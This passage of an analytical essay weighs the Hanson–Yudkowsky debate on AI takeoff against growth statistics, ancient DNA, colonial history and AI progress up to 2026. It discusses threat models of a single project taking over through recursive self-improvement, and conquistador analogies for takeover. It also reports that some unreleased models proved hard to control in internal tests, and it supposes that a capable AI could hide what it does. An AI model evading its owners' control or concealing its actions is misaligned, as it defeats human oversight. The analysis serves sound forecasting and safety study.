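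The years after 2000 allow a rough test of both readings, because Hanson's fits and one of Roodman's use no later data. World product doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. Hanson's series includes De Long's extra growth for new goods, and adding the same allowance after 2000 shortens the observed doubling time to about 16 years.

| Model fitted to data up to 2000 | Doubling time it implies after 2000 | Observed on the same kind of data |
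| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson's sum of four exponentials | about 15 years | about 16 years |
| Hanson's CES combination | about 13 years | about 16 years |
| Roodman's accelerating curve, without shocks | about 10 years | 19 years |

The accelerating curve does much worse. It reaches infinity in 2031, so the economy should have grown about fivefold by 2019, but it only doubled. When Roodman added the figures for 2010 and 2019, extending the data by nineteen years, the median date for reaching infinity moved from 2031 to 2047.

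Hanson's sum of exponentials performs best, as it did in his own test on data up to 1900. This is weak evidence for exponential growth in the industrial era, since almost any forecast of continued growth at the usual rate would have done well. It is also a slight problem for Hanson, who preferred the CES combination and used it to forecast a doubling time in weeks.

The theory of more people and more ideas can explain the slowdown. In the theory's loop, ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. In the twentieth century richer families began to have fewer children, so more output no longer meant more people, which is also why von Foerster's forecast failed. The explanation is good, but it means the curve is reliable only as long as every link in the loop holds.

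AI Impacts notes that the link might return if machines can replace human labour, because more output could buy more workers directly. The theory would then predict renewed acceleration whether or not past growth came in separate modes, and for nearly the same reason Hanson gave in 2008.

Neither reading rules out much faster growth this century. Cold Takes argues that a series of growth modes and a continuous acceleration both make an economic explosion plausible enough to take seriously. Garfinkel, who doubted that growth had accelerated continuously, still thought that two past jumps would suggest a better than even chance of at least one more. He gave no date or speed for that jump, which makes his forecast far weaker than Hanson's.

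### From the shape of growth to the chance of a takeover

Continuous acceleration would undermine Hanson's forecast of a sudden change to a doubling time of weeks. With Roodman's *B* of 0.55 and a last doubling of 19 years, the next doublings would take about 13, 9, 6 and 4 years. The doubling time would not reach a month until the fourteenth doubling, about 40 years after 2019, when the economy would be about 16,000 times larger. In Hanson's 2008 forecast, the economy reaches a similar speed within a few years of the start of the transition. A gradual path would give governments and rival firms decades of warning.

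Continuous acceleration would not make a local takeover more likely. Kremer's mechanism makes a takeover harder for a small project that exchanges no ideas with the world. At a *B* of 0.55, a project one millionth the size of the world economy would grow about 2,000 times more slowly than the world, because it would have so few minds to find ideas. It could keep up only by using everyone else's ideas. A secretive project can do that by reading published research while publishing none of its own, but withholding its ideas gives it only a small advantage as long as its own contribution is small.

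Yudkowsky would reject the comparison, because it measures a project by its size and assumes all minds are about equally good at finding ideas. If an AI thought much faster or better than people, a small project could do a large share of the world's useful thinking. Past population figures can't test this, because human brains changed little over the period that matters for Kremer's curve. The growth record therefore provides no estimate of the effect of better minds, whichever curve fits it best.

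Separate growth modes are not clearly safer either. Christiano explained that a jump in total growth can come from a small group that has been outpacing everyone else for some time. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about 5 percentage points to world growth once it made up a tenth of the total, and about 10 points a year or two later, whoever owned it. He thought this was plausible for AI, though still unlikely to produce a very fast takeoff.

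## Past transitions re-examined: did farming and industry spread, or did their first adopters take over?

Growth figures don't show who gained from the growth, so Hanson's claim that each transition favoured its first adopters less than the one before needs other evidence. His main example in 2008 compared Britain, the rest of Western Europe and the outside world. Geneticists have since sequenced DNA from well over a thousand prehistoric people, so it is now possible to check how far farmers replaced foragers. For industry, economic historians have estimated each country's output since 1700, which allows a direct test of his remark about Britain.

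### Farmers replaced most European foragers

Farming began in the Fertile Crescent of southwest Asia by about 9000 BC and reached central Anatolia, in modern Turkey, by about 8300 BC. Descendants of Anatolian farmers spread across Europe at roughly one kilometre a year. Between 6500 and 4000 BC they mixed with foragers and replaced 70–100% of the local ancestry in most regions, according to *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026).

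In Britain the replacement was nearly complete. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared the DNA of 6 foragers and 67 people from the farming period, who lived in Britain between 8500 and 2500 BC. The farmers got about 74% of their ancestry from the first farmers of the Aegean region and most of the rest from foragers. Most of this mixing happened on the continent, before the farmers' ancestors came to Britain. The researchers found signs of recent mixing with local foragers only in western Scotland. Farming reached the nearby continent a thousand years before Britain, and British foragers seem not to have adopted it in that time.

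Further east, foragers kept their land for much longer. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia*, sequenced 317 ancient genomes and found a genetic boundary running from the Black Sea to the Baltic. West of it, farmers almost totally replaced foragers in many areas. East of it, local forager ancestry prevailed until about 3000 BC. Foragers there mostly went on foraging, so the survival of their ancestry is not evidence that they learned to farm. *The genetic prehistory of the Baltic Sea region* describes how farming arrived in the eastern Baltic with migrants from the steppe.

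A commenter under *Outside View of Singularity* argued in 2008 that AI would be more disruptive than earlier transitions because farming "didn't put any humans out of work". That claim about farming is wrong for most of Europe. Hanson expected farming to have produced larger winners than industry did, and his claim holds up better.

### Foragers who took up farming

The people of central Anatolia seem to have become farmers without much immigration. Feldman, Fernández-Domínguez and colleagues (2019), in *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers*, compared a forager who lived there about 15,000 years ago with five early farmers from the same region. About 90% of the farmers' ancestry came from a population related to that forager. A single forager is a small sample, but earlier studies found similar continuity in the southern Levant and the Zagros Mountains.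 So farming spread between separate peoples near its origin before descendants of the Anatolian farmers carried it across Europe.

Farming spread in North Africa both through migration and through adoption by local people. In *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*, Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025) studied nine people from Tunisia and Algeria who lived before and during the change to food production. At one Tunisian site where people kept sheep or goats and some cattle, two individuals had about 92% local forager ancestry and three others about 76%. But these people had taken up only part of farming, since archaeologists have found no domesticated plants there. Further west, *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* concludes that European migrants introduced farming and that local groups then rapidly adopted it.

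In southern Africa, learning seems to have mattered more than migration in the shift from foraging to herding. Herding spread at 1.4 to 3.3 kilometres a year, faster than farming spread in Europe, and *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition* attributes most of that spread to people copying their neighbours.

Forager ancestry collapsed in most of Europe after farmers arrived, but it lasted much longer in the wetlands and river valleys of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. Olalde and colleagues analysed 112 people from this area and found that about half of their ancestry still came from foragers some three thousand years after the collapse elsewhere. All 43 men from the early and middle farming period carried types of Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, that were common among earlier foragers. But 50 of 71 people carried farmer types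 of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. Forager communities had apparently taken in farmer women, who may have brought knowledge of farming with them. The newcomers' style of farming had less of an advantage there because the land was wet and rich in wild food.

### How much ancestry can show about displacement

A small forager share in later DNA does not prove that farmers killed or expelled the foragers. Farmers can live much more densely than foragers, by one common estimate twenty times as densely. If farmers filled a region at that density and every forager then joined them, foragers would make up only 1 in 21 of the people and supply about 5% of the ancestry. They would have lost their way of life and most of their share of the future population, even if farmers had killed none of them.

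Foragers probably rarely learned farming from farmers, though. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) simulated farmers and foragers who moved, had children and sometimes learned from one another. The simulations matched both the speed of farming's spread and the ancestry of 618 early Europeans only when fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year. This fits Hanson's explanation that innovators displace other people more when knowledge doesn't pass easily between groups. It also shows that knowledge can fail to spread even when people can watch their neighbours use it.

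The first farmers' success did not last everywhere either. After about 2500 BC, people who used Bell Beaker pottery spread from the Lower Rhine area into Britain. Their ancestry replaced 90–100% of that of the local farmers, who had themselves replaced the foragers. *The return of the Beaker Folk* (Armit and Reich, 2021) proposes two hypotheses about how this happened, Beaker Colonisation and Steppe Drift, so the DNA alone does not establish a conquest.

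This second replacement complicates Hanson's trend. Both populations farmed, so one group nearly replaced another without a change of growth mode. If such turnovers were common in prehistory, foragers may have been replaced as much because populations were small and scattered as because of farming. Displacement could then have declined because populations grew and states formed, regardless of growth mode.

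### Britain, its neighbours and Asia since 1700

Angus Maddison's estimates in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) give these shares of world output, in per cent:

| Region | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 | 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Rest of Western Europe | 19.0 | 17.8 | 24.0 | 24.8 | 19.7 | 21.3 | 17.1 |
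| United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 0.2 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 | 30.7 | 25.3 | 24.6 |
| Asia | 61.8 | 59.4 | 38.4 | 24.9 | 18.5 | 24.1 | 37.9 |

Hanson wrote that Britain "did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe", which is true of 1700 to 2001 as a whole but not of the years up to 1870. British output rose from 15% of the rest of Western Europe's in 1700 to 37% in 1870, about a two-and-a-half-fold increase, then fell back to 19% by 2001.

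Hanson also thought that Western Europe gained more on outsiders than Britain gained on Western Europe. This was not yet true in 1870, when the rest of Western Europe had only doubled its output relative to Asia's since 1700, and Britain's gain on its neighbours was larger. It was true by 1913, because the neighbours' output had risen more than threefold relative to Asia's and Britain's gain on them had shrunk to a little over twofold.

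Part of Britain's gain came from faster population growth, but British people also became much richer than their neighbours for a time. Income per person in Britain was about 29% higher than in the rest of Western Europe in 1700, 86% higher in 1870 and 5% higher in 2001.

Britain industrialized first, but by 1913 the United States had the largest share of world output, at 18.9%, more than twice Britain's. It had a growing population, a great deal of land and British techniques to copy. This supports Hanson's view that others can adopt a new growth mode and do better with it than the people who started it.

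The gains from industry took much longer to reach Asia, most of which got little of them for more than a century. Income per person in China fell by about a quarter between 1820 and 1950, while in Britain it quadrupled. China's income per person then rose eightfold by 2001, and Asia as a whole regained the share of world output it had held in 1870. China and India have kept growing faster than Western Europe since then.

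Maddison acknowledged that figures before 1820 involve a good deal of conjecture. Some historians, including Kenneth Pomeranz, disagreed with him about how Asian incomes then compared with European ones. If Asia was richer than he thought, the West's later gain was even larger. The Maddison Project continues his work, and Our World in Data's *World regions according to Maddison Project Database* (2024) describes a version that covers 169 countries up to 2022. The results also depend on which year's prices economists use to compare countries. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* examines this problem with three sets of prices. A change of prices probably couldn't reverse a fall in Asia's share from three-fifths to under a fifth, but it might reverse smaller differences.

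### Output and empire

Output figures count production where it happens, regardless of who rules there. In 1870 Britain produced 9.0% of world output, and India, which Britain ruled, produced another 12.1%. Although Britain had only 2.5% of the world's population, it therefore had authority, at least formally, over more than a fifth of world output and about 22% of the world's people. Including its other colonies would raise both totals.

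A country could also produce a large share of world output and have very little power. China produced about a third of world output in 1820, mainly because it had more than a third of the world's people. The Wire's *Who was most dominant in world trade* describes China and India at that time as small in trade but giants in GDP. Neither could keep European powers out. The industrial transition looks much less equal when measured by who could impose decisions on whom than it does in the table.

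Industry was only one cause of this. The East India Company, a private British firm, began conquering large parts of India in the 1750s, before factories had changed much of the British economy. It governed them until 1858, when the British state took over. Industrial weapons, steamships and railways later helped European states extend and hold their empires. So Britain's political gains set an upper limit on how much control over others industry gave its first adopter.

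The empires were also temporary. India became independent in 1947, and most other colonies followed within a few decades. Comparing 1700 with 2001 therefore misses nearly the whole episode. This makes long-run shares less reassuring about AI, because Yudkowsky feared that a winner would use a temporary lead to make its control permanent.

### The conquistadors

Small groups have also seized large societies without belonging to a faster-growing economy. In a 2020 post for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo used three such cases to argue that an AI might not need an overwhelming lead to take over. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca Empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He was arguing against the view that taking over requires more power than the rest of the world combined, whether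 held from the start or gained by outgrowing everyone else.

Cortés set out in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Maddison put the population of Mexico in 1500 at 7.5 million, about 12,500 people for each of Cortés's men. By 1521 Cortés held the Aztec capital. Native groups hostile to the Aztecs had helped him, and after the victory the Spaniards asserted their authority over these allies too.

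Kokotajlo thought that better technology, experience and strategy were enough to explain such victories. The main reply was that they owed much to disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes how smallpox spread through the Aztec capital in 1521, killed thousands and badly weakened the army. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Afonso's success. A critic replied that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports rather than whole civilisations, and that successful military campaigns are common in history.

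The critic is right that the Portuguese case is weaker, and without it the argument depends on two conquests in which disease helped the invaders. Kokotajlo also chose famous successes, but estimating how often a small group wins requires counting failed expeditions too. Kokotajlo acknowledged not being a historian and wrote that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed this overall opinion.

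Still, the cases count against one step in Hanson's reasoning. He expected interdependence to protect people from displacement, since a newcomer has to deal with suppliers and partners. Cortés depended on local partners to win, and then he ruled them. Interdependence protects people only if the partners can still withdraw their help once the newcomer has grown strong.

Maddison's figures also show that a conquest can barely register in growth statistics. Spain's share of world output rose only from 1.8% in 1500 to 2.1% in 1600, though in that time it conquered Mexico, whose output in 1500 had been about 70% of Spain's. Mexico's share fell from 1.3% to 0.3%, and its population fell to 2.5 million. Spain and Mexico were both farming societies, so the conquest isn't one of Hanson's transitions, but it does show that control can change hands within a few years even when the world economy hardly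 grows.

### Descendants, output and control

Whether the first adopters' advantage shrank between farming and industry depends on the measure. In the table, Western Europe and its four large settler countries count as the early adopters of industry.

| Measure | Farming in Europe | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descendants | Incoming farmers supplied 70–100% of later ancestry in most regions | Early adopters had 14% of world population in 1700, 21% in 1913 and 12% in 2001 |
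| Share of output | Unknown, but probably close to share of population | Early adopters had 22% in 1700, 57% in 1950 and 45% in 2001 |
| Political control | Many separate communities, with no common ruler | A few states ruled much of the world by 1913 and lost most of it after 1945 |

Hanson's trend is clear when measured by descendants. Farmers multiplied, and other people contributed only a small part of the later population's ancestry, while the industrial countries grew for a time and then had fewer children than everyone else. The population shares are only a rough guide to descent, because many people in the settler countries have ancestors from elsewhere, but the difference between the two transitions is very large.

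The trend probably holds for output too, though less strongly. It seems to reverse for political control, since no early farming community ruled anything like the British Empire. Political control is the measure closest to what Yudkowsky feared, and it supports Hanson's argument the least.

Whether the first adopters took over depends as much on the unit as on the measure. Almost no firm did. The inventors and owners of the first factories got rich, but none gained control of Britain, let alone the world. The East India Company came closest, and it had armies and a state behind it. Among countries, Britain tripled its share of world output by 1870 and then lost nearly all of the gain. Among regions, the West's share rose from about a fifth to more than half. At the level of species, no humans lost out to farming or industry, whereas the other human species died out after modern humans spread.

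A single AI project is most like a firm, so this part of the record favours Hanson. But the people a transition displaces may care little whether the winners are united. European foragers lost most of their continent to thousands of farming villages that had no common plan. If machines as a group are the newcomers and humans are the older population, the spread of farming is a bad precedent for humanity, even though no single village took over.

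### How long the leaders stayed ahead

The two best-documented transitions allow a rough check of one of Hanson's explanations, which assumed that a first mover's head start lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling time. Farming reached Britain about 4,300 years after it reached central Anatolia. At Hanson's farming doubling time of 909 years, that is 4.7 doublings, enough for 27-fold growth. By 1950, when growth took off in most of Asia, British output had doubled 3.3 times since 1820, or five times since 1700.

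Measured this way, the lead over the slowest followers was three to five doublings in both cases. This partly supports Hanson's idea that head starts get shorter as growth speeds up, but those head starts still lasted several doublings rather than a fraction of one. If the next economy doubled every month, a similar lead would last three to five months and let the leader grow roughly 10- to 30-fold. A project that began with a tenth of the world economy could end up larger than everyone else combined.

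These are leads over the last people to adopt the new mode. To take over the world, a leader must also stay ahead of its closest rival, and leads over the closest rival were much shorter. Growth in the rest of Western Europe had picked up by the mid-nineteenth century, when Britain's advantage was still at its height.

### What three or four cases can prove

Of the four transitions in Hanson's series, only farming and industry left enough evidence to measure who gained. These two can be compared, but two cases are too few to show a trend. Adding the arrival of humans gives a third case, but the unit being compared then changes each time, from a species to farming villages to Britain.

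An apparent trend is easier to find when there are several measures to choose from. By luck alone, a single measure would fall steadily across three transitions one time in six. With three independent measures, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%. Descendants, output and control are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but a choice between firms, countries, regions and species would raise it again.

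## 2021 to 2026: what AI development has shown so far about growth and spread

AI may be the start of another transition between growth modes, and by late 2026 enough was known about AI to compare it with the forecasts of 2008. Growth figures can show whether a new mode has begun, and the gaps between AI developers are the main evidence about who gains from it.

### World growth in 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The last column of the table adds about 0.7 percentage points a year for new goods, which is De Long's allowance and was included in the series Hanson used.

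| Year | World growth | Doubling time at that rate | Doubling time with the allowance for new goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 20 years | 17 years |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 23 years | 19 years |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3.4% | 21 years | 17 years |

An economy has to grow by about 4.7% a year to double in 15 years. The world economy is growing a little more slowly than that on either measure, so no new growth mode is visible.

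AI has affected growth, but not on the scale of a transition. IMF economists think the AI boom is offsetting the damage from much higher oil and gas prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

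These steady figures are weak evidence about the next few years. Hanson's illustration of a new mode begins with a 6% rise in the growth rate, which would turn 3.1% into 3.3%, a smaller change than the one between 2025 and 2026. So the IMF's figures can rule out a transition that is already well advanced, but not one that is about to start.

Hanson's model suggests looking for a small activity that already grows at the new rate. For industry, he had pointed to scientific journals. The obvious candidate now is computing power for AI, which has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. That is about 34 times as fast as an economy that doubles every 20 years. But Hanson also argued that nearly all such activities slow down when they reach the limits of the surrounding economy. At this rate, the stock of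 AI chips would grow a thousandfold in under six years, and an economy growing at 3% could not keep paying for that for long.

### How much automation would be enough

In 2008 Hanson expected the next speed-up to come from machines that replace human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examined whether such machines could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, because higher output could once again fund more workers. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They found explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

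In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computers. Growth in the model becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In terms of money, this condition means that each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

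Whether the condition holds depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each technology, and the share of tasks that machines do in each sector. If machines do the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold is only 13%.

A simplified version of the model, with round numbers chosen for illustration, shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose the human population is constant, labour earns 60% of income, and machines do a share *f* of the tasks in every sector, including research. Output and spending on chips both grow at the rate *g*. Each 1% of extra research effort eventually makes chips 5% better, AI software 1% better and technology in general 0.3% better.

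The AI workforce grows at a rate *n*, which combines extra spending with better chips and software:

*n* = *g* + 5*fn* + *fn*, so *n* = *g* / (1 − 6*f*)

Output grows through better technology, more AI workers and more ordinary capital:

*g* = 0.3*fn* + 0.6*fn* + 0.4*g*

Putting the first result into the second gives 0.6 = 0.9*f* / (1 − 6*f*), so *f* = 0.6 / 4.5, or about 13%. At that point the AI workforce grows five times as fast as output, mostly because AI helps to improve the chips it runs on. Above 13%, each round of growth leads to a larger one. Chips matter even more in the full model, where automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

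The model also implies that automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. With automation just above the threshold for this outcome, output could take many decades to reach infinity.

This supports Hanson's claim that machine labour could speed up growth enormously, and gives it the causal model that his extrapolation lacked. The shape of the growth is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, because it keeps accelerating instead of settling into a new steady rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a path that combines the two views, in which Yudkowsky's feedback loop causes Hanson's transition between growth modes. AI first improves at a steady rate set by human researchers, but as it takes over the research, each generation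 takes less time to produce the next, and growth accelerates. If there is a minimum time per generation, growth then settles into a new and much faster exponential.

### Weak links

Davidson and colleagues' low threshold depends on the assumption that enough machine work can make up for scarce human work. In many real activities it can't. A hospital with unlimited software still needs nurses, and a laboratory that uses computers to design a million experiments still has to carry them out.

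The CES formula that Hanson used to join growth modes can describe this too, if the power *a* is negative. At *a* = −1, total output is 1 / (1/*x* + 1/*y*), where *x* is machine work and *y* is human work. If both start at 1, output is one half. If machine work then grows without limit while human work stays at 1, output can only double, to 1, because human work limits it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. They studied how automation had contributed to growth in key sectors of the American economy and found that machines had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers had. Automation therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, but the tasks still done by people hold back total output. According to Coey (2026), in the critical essay *Why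 Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the paper forecasts that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that people might detect a growth explosion some time after 2100. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Economists working from similar theories disagree about whether explosive growth requires automating a small part of human work or nearly all of it. Hanson's 2008 view is closer to Jones and Tonetti's, because he expected little from perfecting any single sector. If software makes up 2% of the economy, unlimited free software would make the world only about 2% richer.

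Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but show that machines can overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough. So the disagreement is largely about the pace of automation. Past data are a limited guide to that pace because the machines they cover could not learn new tasks by themselves.

### The feedback loop inside the laboratories

Economy-wide growth would take time to show the effect Yudkowsky cared about most, AI improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure it directly. They multiplied three quantities:

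- how much AI software improves when research effort increases;
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves.

If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or chips. If it is below 1, each round of improvement causes a smaller one, and the effect fades.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many tests. They put the first quantity at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year, and the third at about 6.5. The product exceeds 1 if one more point on the index makes research more than about 15% more productive (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

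The AI company Anthropic provided the only figures that Cunningham and colleagues could use for a rough comparison. Its best model had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the effect of AI on programmers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Engineers the company surveyed in 2026 thought AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues thought the engineers' estimate was very likely too high, but they also thought the figure was rising.

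These numbers give a product of about 0.6. A loop of that strength can't sustain itself, but in the long run it multiplies the effect of new staff and chips by 1 / (1 − 0.6), or two and a half. At a strength of 0.8 the multiplier would be five, and at 1 it would have no limit. A moderate increase from 0.6 would therefore make a very large difference, and this estimate is too rough to show how close the loop is to 1.

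Two months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), reported a speed-up of about this size. It cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

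Lifland and colleagues now all forecast that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a company's best human researchers, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They had previously expected this later.

This is the best evidence so far for Yudkowsky's central claim of 2008, when he told Hanson that growth would change once the output of a design process became its input. Something like this has begun, but it is much milder than a foom. The pace has roughly doubled over more than a year, while thousands of people work with the AI and its makers buy ever more chips.

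The estimate concerns one company, but the loop exists at others too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If several companies speed up at about the same time, each can improve very quickly without gaining much on the others.

Research has bottlenecks too. In the usual model, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that many researchers working in parallel may not get proportionally more done. They may also have to wait for experiments, which themselves need chips. Yudkowsky's 2013 calculation about Moore's law left out this kind of delay. AI might improve quickly at problems with a clear score, such as making a program run faster, while remaining worse at choosing which problems are important.

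### How close the developers are

A project heading for a local takeover should at some point pull away from its rivals. Public tests in October 2026 did not show this, as four companies in two countries were close together at the top. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on an overall index. The best models from OpenAI and Google then had 53, and only one model, from Anthropic, scored higher than Moonshot's.

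Moonshot also promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which would let anyone with enough computers run it. By this measure, the best model that anyone could soon download was about as good as most of the leading models that companies sold only as a service. This fits Hanson's expectation that information would leak and rivals would quickly adopt new methods.

The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has also fallen fast. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods reduced the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model of 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about two and a half each year, so a developer who waits five years needs only about a hundredth of the computing to reach the same ability.

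But leaders may gain more from new methods than followers do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in the first stage of training cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.5 each year for small models and 2.5 for the largest ones. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 13. A cheap copy of an old model is also little help in competing with the owner of a far better new one. So falling costs are good evidence that AI will spread, but weak evidence that the gap between leaders and followers will close.

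The gains have been uneven among countries. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for computer chips and other AI equipment. Thirty-two countries produce 95% of world growth, down from 54 in the IMF's April figures, though an oil shock caused by war explains part of that concentration. The industrial transition also started unevenly.

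### Models that stay inside

Public tests compare only the models that companies have released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report on stronger models that the two companies have not released. According to the summary in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), the sources described systems far more capable than anything on sale, some of which were difficult or even impossible to control during internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer limited products based on them, or stop training stronger ones.

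A company that uses its best AI only for its own research is a problem for Hanson's argument. In his account, the gains spread because outsiders can copy a new method, buy what it produces or trade with its owner. Such a company keeps outsiders from doing the first two, at least for a time. It resembles UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company.

Two differences from UberTool support Hanson's argument. At least two companies have such models, and these companies depend on others for chips, electricity, money and land. Unlike an AI in a basement, their projects need planning permission, and local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

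How long this dependence lasts may be decisive. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI can improve AI software, improve chip designs, and help factories make more chips. Forethought gives the first loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, the second 65% and the third 80%.

One company could run the software loop almost entirely in-house. The chip loops involve designers, manufacturers and suppliers in many countries, who could demand a share of the gains or sell to rivals. The software loop therefore fits a local takeover best, but it is also the least likely to sustain itself. Its odds of doing so are still about even, far higher than Hanson's figure of less than 1% for a sudden takeover might suggest, although a takeover would require other things too.

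The leading AI companies are closely matched today, but they may not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues expect that if AI progress becomes self-sustaining, small differences in skill between companies could turn into large differences in power. This follows from hyperbolic growth, in which a small lead keeps widening. So far, AI's contribution to its own progress has probably been too weak to have this effect.

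### Hanson's position since 2021

In a 2022 blog post, "Foom Update", Hanson wrote that he still thought a foom unlikely and saw little in recent AI to change his mind. The new systems used fairly simple designs and enormous amounts of data, and they did almost nothing to improve themselves. The best one was also not much better than the second or third best, which he took as weak evidence against a single dominant system.

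The first of these two observations was true in 2022 but no longer is, because AI now does a good part of the leading companies' research. The second still holds for released models. Hanson used both as evidence against a foom, so the change in the first should count somewhat in favour of one.

In "AI Risk, Again" (2023), Hanson restated his growth forecast with wider margins. He expected the next transition within the next few centuries if past trends continue. It would last about a decade, and the economy might then double every few months or faster. This forecast is slower and vaguer than his 2008 forecast. It is more consistent with the data, since it no longer depends on the disputed precision of the CES fit, but it is much harder to test because almost any date before 2300 would match it.

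He still named AI as the most likely cause. His main objection to the takeover scenario was now that it required several unlikely things to all happen. An AI would have to find a far better way to improve itself than any of its rivals had. The method would have to keep working over a huge range of improvement. The AI's goals would have to change drastically along the way, and its owners would have to fail to notice or stop it.

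A long list of conditions makes an outcome less likely only if the conditions are fairly independent, and these are not. An AI good enough at research to find a much better method is probably also better at hiding what it does. The reports from inside Anthropic and OpenAI also weaken the last condition, because employees have noticed that some models are hard to control and their companies have not found a reliable solution.

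### Yudkowsky's position since 2021

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of discussions between Yudkowsky and other AI researchers, including Paul Christiano, who expected a more gradual takeoff. In them, Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had produced general abilities earlier than he had argued it would when debating Hanson. In 2008 he had expected an AI to rely much more on self-improvement to get from narrow skills to broad ones.

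If general ability comes from training on vast amounts of data and computing power, developing it takes a large organisation, and rivals can see roughly what that organisation is doing, which favours Hanson. But Hanson also expected progress to come from many small insights and from specialised systems that trade with each other. One general method has worked for translation, programming and mathematics, which is closer to Yudkowsky's belief that a few deep ideas would achieve a lot.

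Yudkowsky and Christiano did find something to bet on, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay on their dispute. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. AIs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this outcome about twice as likely as Christiano had, so it is weak evidence, about one bit, for his view of the pace of progress. But two companies reached the standard within days of each other, which fits Hanson's view of who gains from progress better than Yudkowsky's.

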